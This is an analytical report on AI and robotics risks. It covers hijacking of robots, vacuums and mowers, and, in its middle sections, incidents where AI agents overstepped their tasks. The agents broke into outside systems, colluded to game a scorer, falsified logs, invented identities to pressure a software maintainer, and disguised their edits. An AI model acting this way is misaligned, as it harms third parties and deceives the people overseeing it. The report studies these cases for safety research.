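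Cotra thinks the two camps rarely persuade each other because they start from different stretches of history. Those who expect slow change look at the past 150 years, when growth in leading economies stayed at about 2% a year even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Those who expect fast change look at the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year. Each camp can also explain away the other's arguments, the first because it has heard many predictions of a boom that never came, and the second because it thinks sceptics always assume some bottleneck will appear.

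Collier asked both of them what they would watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra named several things:

- **Hands.** She would like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving. She would also want to know whether engineers could build a very good hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how.
- **General-purpose robot software.** If it stopped improving, she would expect self-sufficient AI to take longer by the robot route.
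- **The AI supply chain.** She would expect robots of any kind to take over more of the tasks in chip making and power production. If they didn't, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought.

Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role.

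Cotra and Lee could therefore both take the same development as support for their views. If chip factories filled with specialised machines but kept a few human attendants, Cotra would see the automation she predicted, and Lee would see people still doing the last one per cent.

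## The view that hijacked machines are the nearer danger

Software already controls many robots, cars, drones and pumps that can hurt people, whereas scepticism about robots mostly concerns machines that nobody has built yet. People who hold this view expect the first serious harm to come from someone taking over existing machines, perhaps with an AI system doing much of the technical work. The attacker would supply the intent, so the AI would need no goals of its own, and the attack would not depend on robots that can build other robots.

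### A software update away

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, give the fullest statement of the view. (Vermeer is the RAND scientist who also worked on the extinction study.) They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The same hardware works for whoever controls the software, so a company that sells 100,000 delivery robots has also built 100,000 machines that an attacker could use. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for a dishonest employee, because it is already inside the home or workplace that it attacks.

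They sort the possible attacks by who carries them out and how much harm results:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | A mass-casualty attack | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
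| Hostile states | Threats against leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |

A hijacked robot appeals to an individual attacker because it lowers the risk of injury or arrest. Groups and states could do more because they could control more machines at once. In the worst cases, a state or a misaligned AI exploits a flaw that many robots share. Vermeer and colleagues imagine a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow because robots had already replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them. Willingly handing work to machines would thus make a hijacking more damaging.

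The table lists scenarios without probabilities. The worst ones depend on artificial general intelligence, and experts disagree about when it will arrive, as Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge. They think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices would reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

### Why general-purpose robots are riskier

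A hijacker can make a robot do only what its body allows. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba, a small robot vacuum, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The vacuum can film a room or trip someone, while a capable humanoid could open doors, carry things and use tools made for people. Vermeer and colleagues call robotic capabilities "impact multipliers" because the capabilities that make a robot more useful also increase the harm it could do.

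General-purpose robots may also be easier to attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, concludes that each added capability gives attackers more to aim at. Attackers can interfere only with perception in a device that just recognises faces, but if a robot also talks, plans, moves objects, remembers and uses other software, they can interfere with any of these functions, and an error in one may spread to the rest. A general-purpose robot could therefore be both more likely to be hijacked and more harmful afterwards.

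Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable model. They think a robot without that computing power would be less useful to an attacker with advanced AI. That is true once someone cuts the robot's connection, but until then the limitation offers little protection because the model can run remotely.

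### Where hijacking fits among other risks

Perlo and colleagues place malicious attacks within a wider classification of the risks from embodied AI:

- **Physical:** deliberate harm, and accidents such as a robot putting a full glass on a tilted table.
- **Informational:** loss of privacy, and false information from a machine that people trust.
- **Economic:** lost jobs, greater inequality, and power concentrated among the owners of robots.
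- **Social:** discrimination, unclear responsibility for injuries, machines whose decisions nobody can explain, and unhealthy attachments to them.

The main risks from hijacking are deliberate harm and loss of privacy. Most of the other risks can arise while a robot is working for its lawful owner, and better security would not remove them. If a robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ by mistake, the hospital faces a question of liability even though nobody hacked the robot.

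Perlo and colleagues regard commercially available machines, including four-legged robots and driving assistants, as the immediate source of deliberate harm, since armies don't yet widely use fully autonomous robots. An attacker may not need to hack the machine, because researchers have shown that people can use prompts to make some robots run by language models carry out harmful acts.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

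The best-documented weaknesses in walking robots are in those made by Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoids and quadrupeds. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports on a backdoor in one of its earlier robots. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the backdoor intentional. Unitree replied that the flaw did not affect its newer quadruped, the Go2, or its humanoids.

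Less than six months later, researchers published a different flaw that gave an attacker complete wireless control of two quadrupeds, including the Go2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. An infected robot could also pass the infection to other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range without anyone's help. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

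The closest real counterpart to RAND's warning about software updates appeared in February 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, states that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's updates and its robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product the company then sold. An attacker would still have to deliver the altered update to the robots, and the entry does not report an actual attack.

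In August 2026 a researcher named Laflamme disclosed more ways to take full control of a version of the G1. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that he tested the spread between robots on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far an infection would travel in a warehouse. Unitree fixed a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward. Laflamme praised the company's cooperation, but as of 27 August SC Media had found no public confirmation of a fix for the robot's own software. Owners can keep such a robot on a separate network, though Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* notes that this reduces exposure but doesn't fix the design.

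A robot can also be a security problem while working as its maker intended. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. They also ran an AI agent on the robot, which moved from examining other computer systems to preparing attacks on them. A humanoid inside an office could therefore help an intruder without moving. Unitree, however, said in a statement reported by Pandaily that its robots work offline by default and, once an owner connects them, send only basic information such as serial numbers and health status.

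Unitree's record doesn't show that its rivals are safer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, despite the flaws they found in it. Andreas Makris, one of those colleagues, also helped find the September 2025 flaw and later broke into a different company's lawnmowers. So few people do this work that the list of known flaws partly reflects which robots they chose to examine.

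### Vacuums, lawnmowers and cars

In February 2026 a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, which then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

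The main facts are well supported. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, also gives a figure of about 7,000 and states that the flaw allowed remote control. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it adds little independent evidence. DroneXL (2026) provides more, reporting that DJI acknowledged the flaw and said it had found it itself in late January. DJI also told The Verge, a technology news site, that it had fixed the flaw, shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data, including the journalist's own review unit. DJI's first fix had not reached all of its servers.

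The coding assistant made Azdoufal's work easier, but he reached so many devices because DJI's servers didn't check which ones he owned. A later paper on consumer robots, whose main title is also *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), draws the stronger conclusion that anyone with access to the best AI tools can now do work that used to take deep knowledge of robots. It describes AI-assisted break-ins to a lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton worn to help a person move. The lawnmower's flaws affected at least 267 connected devices, and the exoskeleton had weaknesses in the control of its motors. But three successes don't show how often an untrained person would fail, and Azdoufal was a software engineer.

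A lawnmower can do more physical damage than a vacuum. In May 2026 Makris showed that thousands of Yarbo mowers, which operate in more than 30 countries, shared an administrator password, according to TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*. He took control of one that weighed 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) adds that he steered it from Germany and nearly ran over an editor from The Verge in the United States. The demonstration showed that someone could direct a heavy machine at a person on another continent. Makris, Azdoufal and Laflamme all disclosed what they found, so these cases are much better evidence of how exposed the machines were than of how many criminals want to use them.

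The evidence on vehicles is thinner, and RAND's hijacked cars, lorries and locomotives are all hypothetical. Feng and colleagues describe false signals that stop a vehicle's laser scanner from detecting obstacles or mislead the vehicle about its location. Li and colleagues add that small changes to what a camera sees can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. These attacks deceive the car without taking it over, and the attacker usually has to be nearby. A breach of the servers that supply a fleet's maps and software could affect many more cars at once.

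### Water works and simulated plants

Attackers have already used AI against an industrial target, the water utility in Monterrey. The intrusion was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026 that stole a vast amount of data from several Mexican government organisations. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude wrote the main program, which ran to 17,000 lines, and the attackers used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish.

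The techniques were well known. Dragos says the difference was speed, because Claude took hours to write and improve tools that would normally take days or weeks. Claude also needed only hours in the office network to spot the server linked to the control systems. The attackers might well have overlooked that server. Utilities have therefore lost some of the protection that came from intruders not understanding what they had found.

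Even so, the attack on that server failed. Dragos has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt a plant, and it thinks current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The company sells security for industrial networks, so it has a reason to recommend more monitoring, as it does, but no obvious reason to play down the threat.

AI systems have done better in simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for computer attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. It completed the simulated industrial attack, and it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Before these results, AISI had estimated that the length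 of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

The model's success rate of 3 in 10 on the industrial attack is more worrying if failure costs nothing. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing would have a

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

chance of succeeding at least once. But AISI's networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. In a defended plant, a failed attempt might alert the staff and make the next one harder. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

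*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June benchmark with a wider set of practice networks, found similar strengths and clearer weaknesses. AI agents completed a fair share of realistic attacks, including some that required breaking into a network and spreading through it. But their results varied across repeated tests, and they often failed at long sequences of steps after getting in. They also fell for honeypots, decoy systems set up to catch intruders, and left signs that could alert defenders. People directed the AI in Monterrey and set the tasks in these tests. The next section covers intrusions that AI agents carried out on their own.

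### From access to harm

Equipment varies, so an attack on one maker's robots may not work on another's. If each of 10,000 robots had an independent 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year, about 100 would be hijacked, and almost never more than 150. If all 10,000 shared the same software and the same flaw, the average would still be 100, but there would be a 1% chance of losing every robot at once. RAND's worst scenarios require this kind of shared flaw. The DJI and Yarbo cases show that one company's products can share such a flaw, but neither case gave access to another company's products. Variety would protect people less if most robots depended on the same few AI models, as Kokotajlo imagines.

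Isolating networks also helps. An attacker on the internet can't directly reach a robot that its owner never connects, or a plant whose controls have no link to the office. But companies often want that link because managers need data from the plant. The server in Monterrey was there to pass information between the office and the plant. Isolation from the internet also doesn't stop an attacker within Bluetooth range.

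People on the spot can often press an emergency stop, unplug a charger, close a valve by hand or get out of a lawnmower's way. Feng and colleagues call the physical layer of a robot, which includes its motors and power supply, the last line of defence against physical harm. An emergency stop works best when it acts directly on the power or the motors. A stop button that only sends a request to the robot's main software may be useless if the intruder controls that software. Running a plant by hand also requires staff who remember how.

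Battery life limits humanoids more than most machines. Lee's imagined prototype runs for an hour or two, so a hijacker using a similar robot would have to finish quickly or find somewhere to recharge it. Cars can travel much further, and pumps have a permanent power supply. A hijacker who only wants to spy on a robot's owner can leave the robot on its charger.

A hijacker's largest obstacle is often making a machine do something useful after gaining access to it. Complete control of a humanoid robot's computers doesn't make the robot physically more capable, so if its owner can't get it to open an unfamiliar door reliably, a hijacker probably can't either. Similarly, someone who breaks into a waterworks' computers has to learn what each pump does and which changes would cause harm before operators or automatic protections responded.

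A human hijacker would also struggle to control large numbers of machines. Looking once through the cameras of 7,000 vacuums, at ten seconds each, would take more than 19 hours, and steering them all would take thousands of people. RAND's larger scenarios therefore depend on AI to direct the machines as well as to break into them.

An attacker who only wants disruption can avoid much of this difficulty. Vermeer and colleagues mention disabling autonomous cars to create traffic jams, which requires no skilled driving. Attacks that stop machines or spy through them are therefore more plausible with today's technology than an army of hijacked humanoids. But companies are working to give robots better hands and more capable planners, and a hijacker would benefit from those improvements too.

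## Whether AI systems have tried to take control of machines

The five views differ first on whether AI systems would try to gain more control at all and, if so, whether they would try to control hardware. According to the instrumental-goal argument, capable systems will have a reason to seek more control. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published cases in which AI agents, models that work on their own through many steps, went well beyond what anyone had asked them to do.

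A case would have to meet three conditions to count as evidence that an AI system seeks control of machines. First, nobody asked for the action. The Monterrey intrusion doesn't meet this condition because people directed it. Second, the action lies outside the agent's task. Claude Mythos Preview's simulated attack on an industrial control system doesn't meet this condition because AISI's testers had assigned it the attack. Third, the agent is trying to get lasting control of a physical device, such as a robot, a vehicle or a pump. Opening a valve once to get past an obstacle wouldn't meet this condition.

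Agents broke into many servers in 2026. Servers are physical devices, but they have no actuators, so an agent that runs code on one gains computing power and data without being able to move anything. There are also reports that a language model running a robot resisted being switched off, but people had already given the model control of that robot. The reports are therefore better evidence about whether AI systems try to keep control of machines than about whether they try to take it.

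### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. One of the METR researchers, Cotra, proposed the idea of self-sufficient AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

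The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve secret data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. These included over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

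Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But the reasoning they wrote out as they worked shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the flag. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and only secondarily to find solutions. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check they expected.

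According to the transcripts, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because it might help with the cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The same report quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

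The agents did acquire resources. They ran code on a cloud computer that someone else had rented, and they obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. This fits the prediction that a system will gather whatever helps with its goal. But their activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply once many of the runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

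Some agents also ruined their own chances of finishing their tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. A drive to stay in operation would not easily explain this. It would make more sense if an agent treated the success of other copies as its own, which is close to Yamakawa's point that a copy can carry on an AI's goals. A simpler reason, also found in the transcripts, is that many of the volunteers had already seen the flag and expected to fail anyway, so they had little to lose.

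At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about oversight, because a person who reads a false log is misled even if the agent wrote it to fool the scorer.

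The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data came from 7 July or later. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. That model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the rest.

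The agents targeted the scorer, OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers. The attack meets the first two conditions, since nobody asked for it and the agents recognised that it was outside their task. It does not meet the third, because the agents wanted information about a test and no robot, vehicle or industrial plant was involved.

### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The models' task was to break into a fictional company and find a flag. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

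Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional one's name. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the systems were real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
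- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The second case shows most clearly how far an agent will go to complete a minor part of its task. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Money was only an instrumental goal, and Mythos 5 stopped seeking it after finding an email provider that didn't require a number.

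Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the false statement about internet access explains much of the models' behavior. In a later assessment, which counts four incidents, Anthropic reports that a much wider scan found no others of similar or greater severity. The same outside company had built all four tests. The models were trying to capture flags, and they broke into databases, software and cloud accounts, but no machinery.

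### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so faulty set-ups explain less of what happened there. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

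Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

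In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 acted as it did. The agent was trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a badly written prompt had led it to conclude that it couldn't do so without going beyond the task. But AISI says this can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

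No agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment or take control of a machine. One agent came closest to lasting control by leaving accounts and files, with instructions, for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Otherwise that agent relied on persuasion, which it was not very good at. Persuasion is one of the ways Yudkowsky, Soares and Karnofsky expect an AI to gain power without a body.

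### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then studied similar behaviour in simulation, where nobody outside could be affected. On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the real target will later install.)

A failure to tell Astra where its task ended can't explain all of its attacks on the wrong targets. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that AISI found the model still went out of scope in a minority of cases when the instructions stated the scope explicitly. The attacks were on simulated software, so this result is not direct evidence about machines.

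So none of these four cases meets the third condition. They all come from cybersecurity tests, so they can't rule out that an agent elsewhere has taken over a robot, vehicle or plant without being asked to.

### Would the same behaviour extend to machines?

On one reading, the agents would have taken machines too if machines had been useful and within reach. They took whatever they needed for the next step, whether a password, a stranger's rented computer or a maintainer's trust, and showed no special interest in any of these for its own sake. An agent managing a warehouse might, for example, take over the robots in the next building because its own were too slow, without wanting to be independent of people.

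On the other reading, the incidents were side effects of training and faulty tests. Developers had switched off safeguards, some tasks were impossible, and Anthropic had told its models that nothing they encountered was real. The agents had also been told to break into computers, which blurs the line between permitted and forbidden targets. An agent that stacks shelves has no permission to attack anything. It might also be more reluctant to take over machines that can injure someone, although none of these cases tested that.

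The absence of machines from the record doesn't favour either reading. Suppose R₁ is the claim that overreach would extend to machines and R₂ the claim that it wouldn't. Bayes' rule says how the evidence E should change the odds between them:

odds after = odds before × P(E | R₁) ÷ P(E | R₂).

Here E is the fact that no agent tried to take control of a machine. The agents were trying to score well on software tasks, and controlling a machine would not have helped. E therefore has a probability close to 1 under both claims, so observing it barely changes the odds.

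Faulty set-ups explain much of what happened at Anthropic, but they don't explain the AISI runs in which the agents had what they needed, or Astra's behaviour under explicit instructions. OpenAI doesn't treat its own incident as merely a faulty test either. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, says OpenAI also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

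Behaviour produced by training can still be harmful, because a model can carry a habit learned in training into new settings. If training has taught a model to get a high score by any available route, it could use a machine to do so. But there is very little sign that the agents wanted independence. They abandoned things that stopped being useful, and some gave up their own runs. This evidence makes the first reading more plausible for machines that would help with a task, and doesn't support the stronger idea that today's systems want machines in order to do without people.

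### A test that would separate the readings

Researchers could give an agent a task that it can certainly complete, state in writing which systems it may use, and put a machine it may not use on the same network. Controlling the machine would make the task much easier in half the runs and would be useless in the rest. Each run would continue for some time after the agent finished the task, to show whether it gave up control of anything it had taken over.

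If the incidents were due to faulty tests, the agent should leave the machine alone in both halves of the experiment. If it overreaches for the sake of its task, it should take the machine when that helps and give it up afterwards. Neither explanation predicts that an agent would take a useless machine or keep one after finishing. The researchers could also tell some agents that their operators planned to replace them, which on Carlsmith's account should give those agents more reason to seize the machine.

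The test would need many runs. If an agent takes control of the machine with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 300 runs with no cases would only show that the true rate was probably below 1%. Researchers would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of behaviour as rare as the breaches in Anthropic's review.

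A harder problem is that the agent may suspect it is being tested. Mythos 5 reasoned its way into treating the real internet as a simulation. An agent might therefore seize a simulated pump only because it believes the pump isn't real, or leave it alone only because it recognises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It would help to test with a real but harmless device, such as a small robot arm in a locked room with a power switch outside.

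Researchers also couldn't rely on the agent's stated reasons. Futurum Group reports that Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves monitors less text to examine. Changing one condition at a time and comparing what the agent does would give better evidence of its motives, but this requires access to the model. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators could read what the agents had written but couldn't run the main model again. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers.

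## How well robots work with today's AI

An AI system still has to make a robot do something useful, whether it seizes the robot or the owner connects the two. Brooks doubted in 2025 that robots would soon have the dexterity for most human work. Results from 2026 show quick progress with solid objects on tables, but robots still struggle with cloth, plugs and long household jobs. Companies ran most of the tests on their own systems, so the few outside tests deserve particular weight.

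### How developers train a robot model

A vision-language-action model usually begins as a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text. Its developers then train it to imitate recordings of robots at work, typically with a person controlling the robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, write the goal of this training as

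max_θ E_D [log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)].

Here D is the collection of recordings and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. The model predicts the next chunk of actions (a) from recent camera images and joint positions (o) and some context (C), such as the instruction. Training adjusts θ to make the actions in the recordings as likely as possible.

A model trained this way copies clumsy demonstrations along with skilful ones, and may average two good methods into a bad one. Developers have too few recordings to discard the poor ones, so Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies top quality, no mistakes and a fast pace. Without these labels, the model did worse on every task in the comparison, especially in successes per hour.

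A second network in the same system generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which the action model uses as goals. A supervisor could in principle check these pictures to see what the robot is about to do, but a new set arrives about every four seconds, too fast for one person to check them for many robots.

Robots can also learn from practice. *π*0.6* (2025), an earlier Physical Intelligence paper, describes a model that got better at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes by practising. Practice can teach a robot to recover from mistakes that no demonstrator made, but each attempt takes real time, and someone may have to clear up after a failure. Physical Intelligence later added recordings of these attempts to π0.7's training data. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7, a single general model, then performed about as well as the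 separate models that had practised each task, and it folded laundry and assembled boxes faster.

Simulated practice is cheaper because a simulated robot can't break anything. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. The company's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, generated thousands of simulated trials for it from a single scene recorded with real cameras, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). But friction, cloth and liquids don't behave quite the same in simulation as in reality.

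Video of people is another source of training data. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose initial training in physical tasks used only such videos, with robot recordings added later. The finished model did about as well as leading commercial models on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes. The evidence on movement is a set of examples, though, and a model can understand a physical task without being able to perform it.

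Part of Brooks's objection is that videos don't record how hard a hand presses. Google's newest model partly addresses this, because its training included 5,000 hours of touch data, which Google uses to transfer skills between robots. This weakens Brooks's claim that nobody has the right data, but 5,000 hours may not be enough, and Infobae gives no separate figure for how much the touch data helped.

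### Why the data are scarce

Training data for robots is scarcer than text and harder to collect. People wrote most of the text on the internet for one another, and AI companies could collect it afterwards. People rarely record their joint angles and grip strength during everyday tasks such as cooking, so a robot company has to provide the robot, the room, the objects and usually the operator. One of the largest collections belongs to the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, according to the reference list of *ActionCodec2* (2026). One person recording for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to produce that much. Large language models train on trillions of words, whereas someone reading aloud for 100,000 hours at 150 words a minute would read about 900 million.

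The comparison is rough, since an hour of video contains much more than the words someone could read in that time. Robot recordings are also less reusable than text, because a movement that suits one arm may be wrong for a longer or heavier one. Google DeepMind (2026) tested how quickly its on-device model could learn to use two robots that were new to it. With more hours of data per task, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other, so even the better one still failed about a quarter of the time.

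Computing power doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% as much training computation as leading models in other fields. It adds that the shortage of data could ease quickly as companies deploy more robots and simulation improves. If so, progress might speed up just as robots became common, because each working robot would also collect training data.

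### What the companies report

In Google's July 2026 tests, Gemini Robotics 2's success rate varied widely by task. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but tied a rubbish bag in 44% and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, which collected the figures from other news reports. The robots also paused to plan movements that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

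Version 2.5 followed less than four months later. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so if they applied to the ziplock bag, its success rate would rise from 40% to between 52% and 80%. Google has given the model only to its robotics partners, so other researchers can't easily check the figures.

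Physical Intelligence has tested its model on robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in the training data. Ai and colleagues gave the robots sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. They report a high overall success rate and a large improvement on two earlier models, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure how new an instruction is when the training data is so large and varied.

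The researchers also tested whether the model was following instructions or repeating habits from its training data. That data showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked for the opposite. The new model was much better at this than its predecessors. In another test, the model folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It did as well as expert operators controlling the same arms. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people, but the operators had never used those arms before, and anyone folding the shirt by hand would presumably have been much faster.

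A person could coach π0.7 through an unfamiliar job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, by speaking each step. The researchers could then use the coaching to train a planner that gave the steps instead. An owner might therefore be able to teach a robot new work without programming it, but a coached demonstration does not show that the robot could have worked out how to use the air fryer by itself.

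Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 has had more outside testing. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports five repeated runs on a set of tasks, some of which were included in training. On those familiar tasks, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar in 87% of attempts, but never fitted a part onto a square peg. On tasks it had not seen, it succeeded about 24% of the time. These results show that performance can fall sharply outside familiar tasks, though they don't contradict the company's claims for its newer model.

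Scientific conferences accepted the papers on π0.5 and its 2025 successor, so other researchers have reviewed the methods. That makes the papers better evidence than a company video, but reviewers don't usually repeat the robot trials.

Google also reports that its robots are now harder to trick into doing something dangerous. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of instructions that disguise unsafe requests. Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier planner. However, a determined attacker could keep trying new wordings, and Infobae reports that nobody outside the company has verified the result.

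### Language models that run robots

Other tests use general language models, which developers didn't build for robots. Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop, compared such models with people on household errands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 95% for people and 40% for the best models. The models had most trouble with planning movements over several steps and with understanding people. The test covered only the planning layer, so the difference wasn't due to physical clumsiness. Models with extra training in physical reasoning did no better. But the scores date from October 2025, before any of the 2026 models came out, so they are a poor guide to current models.

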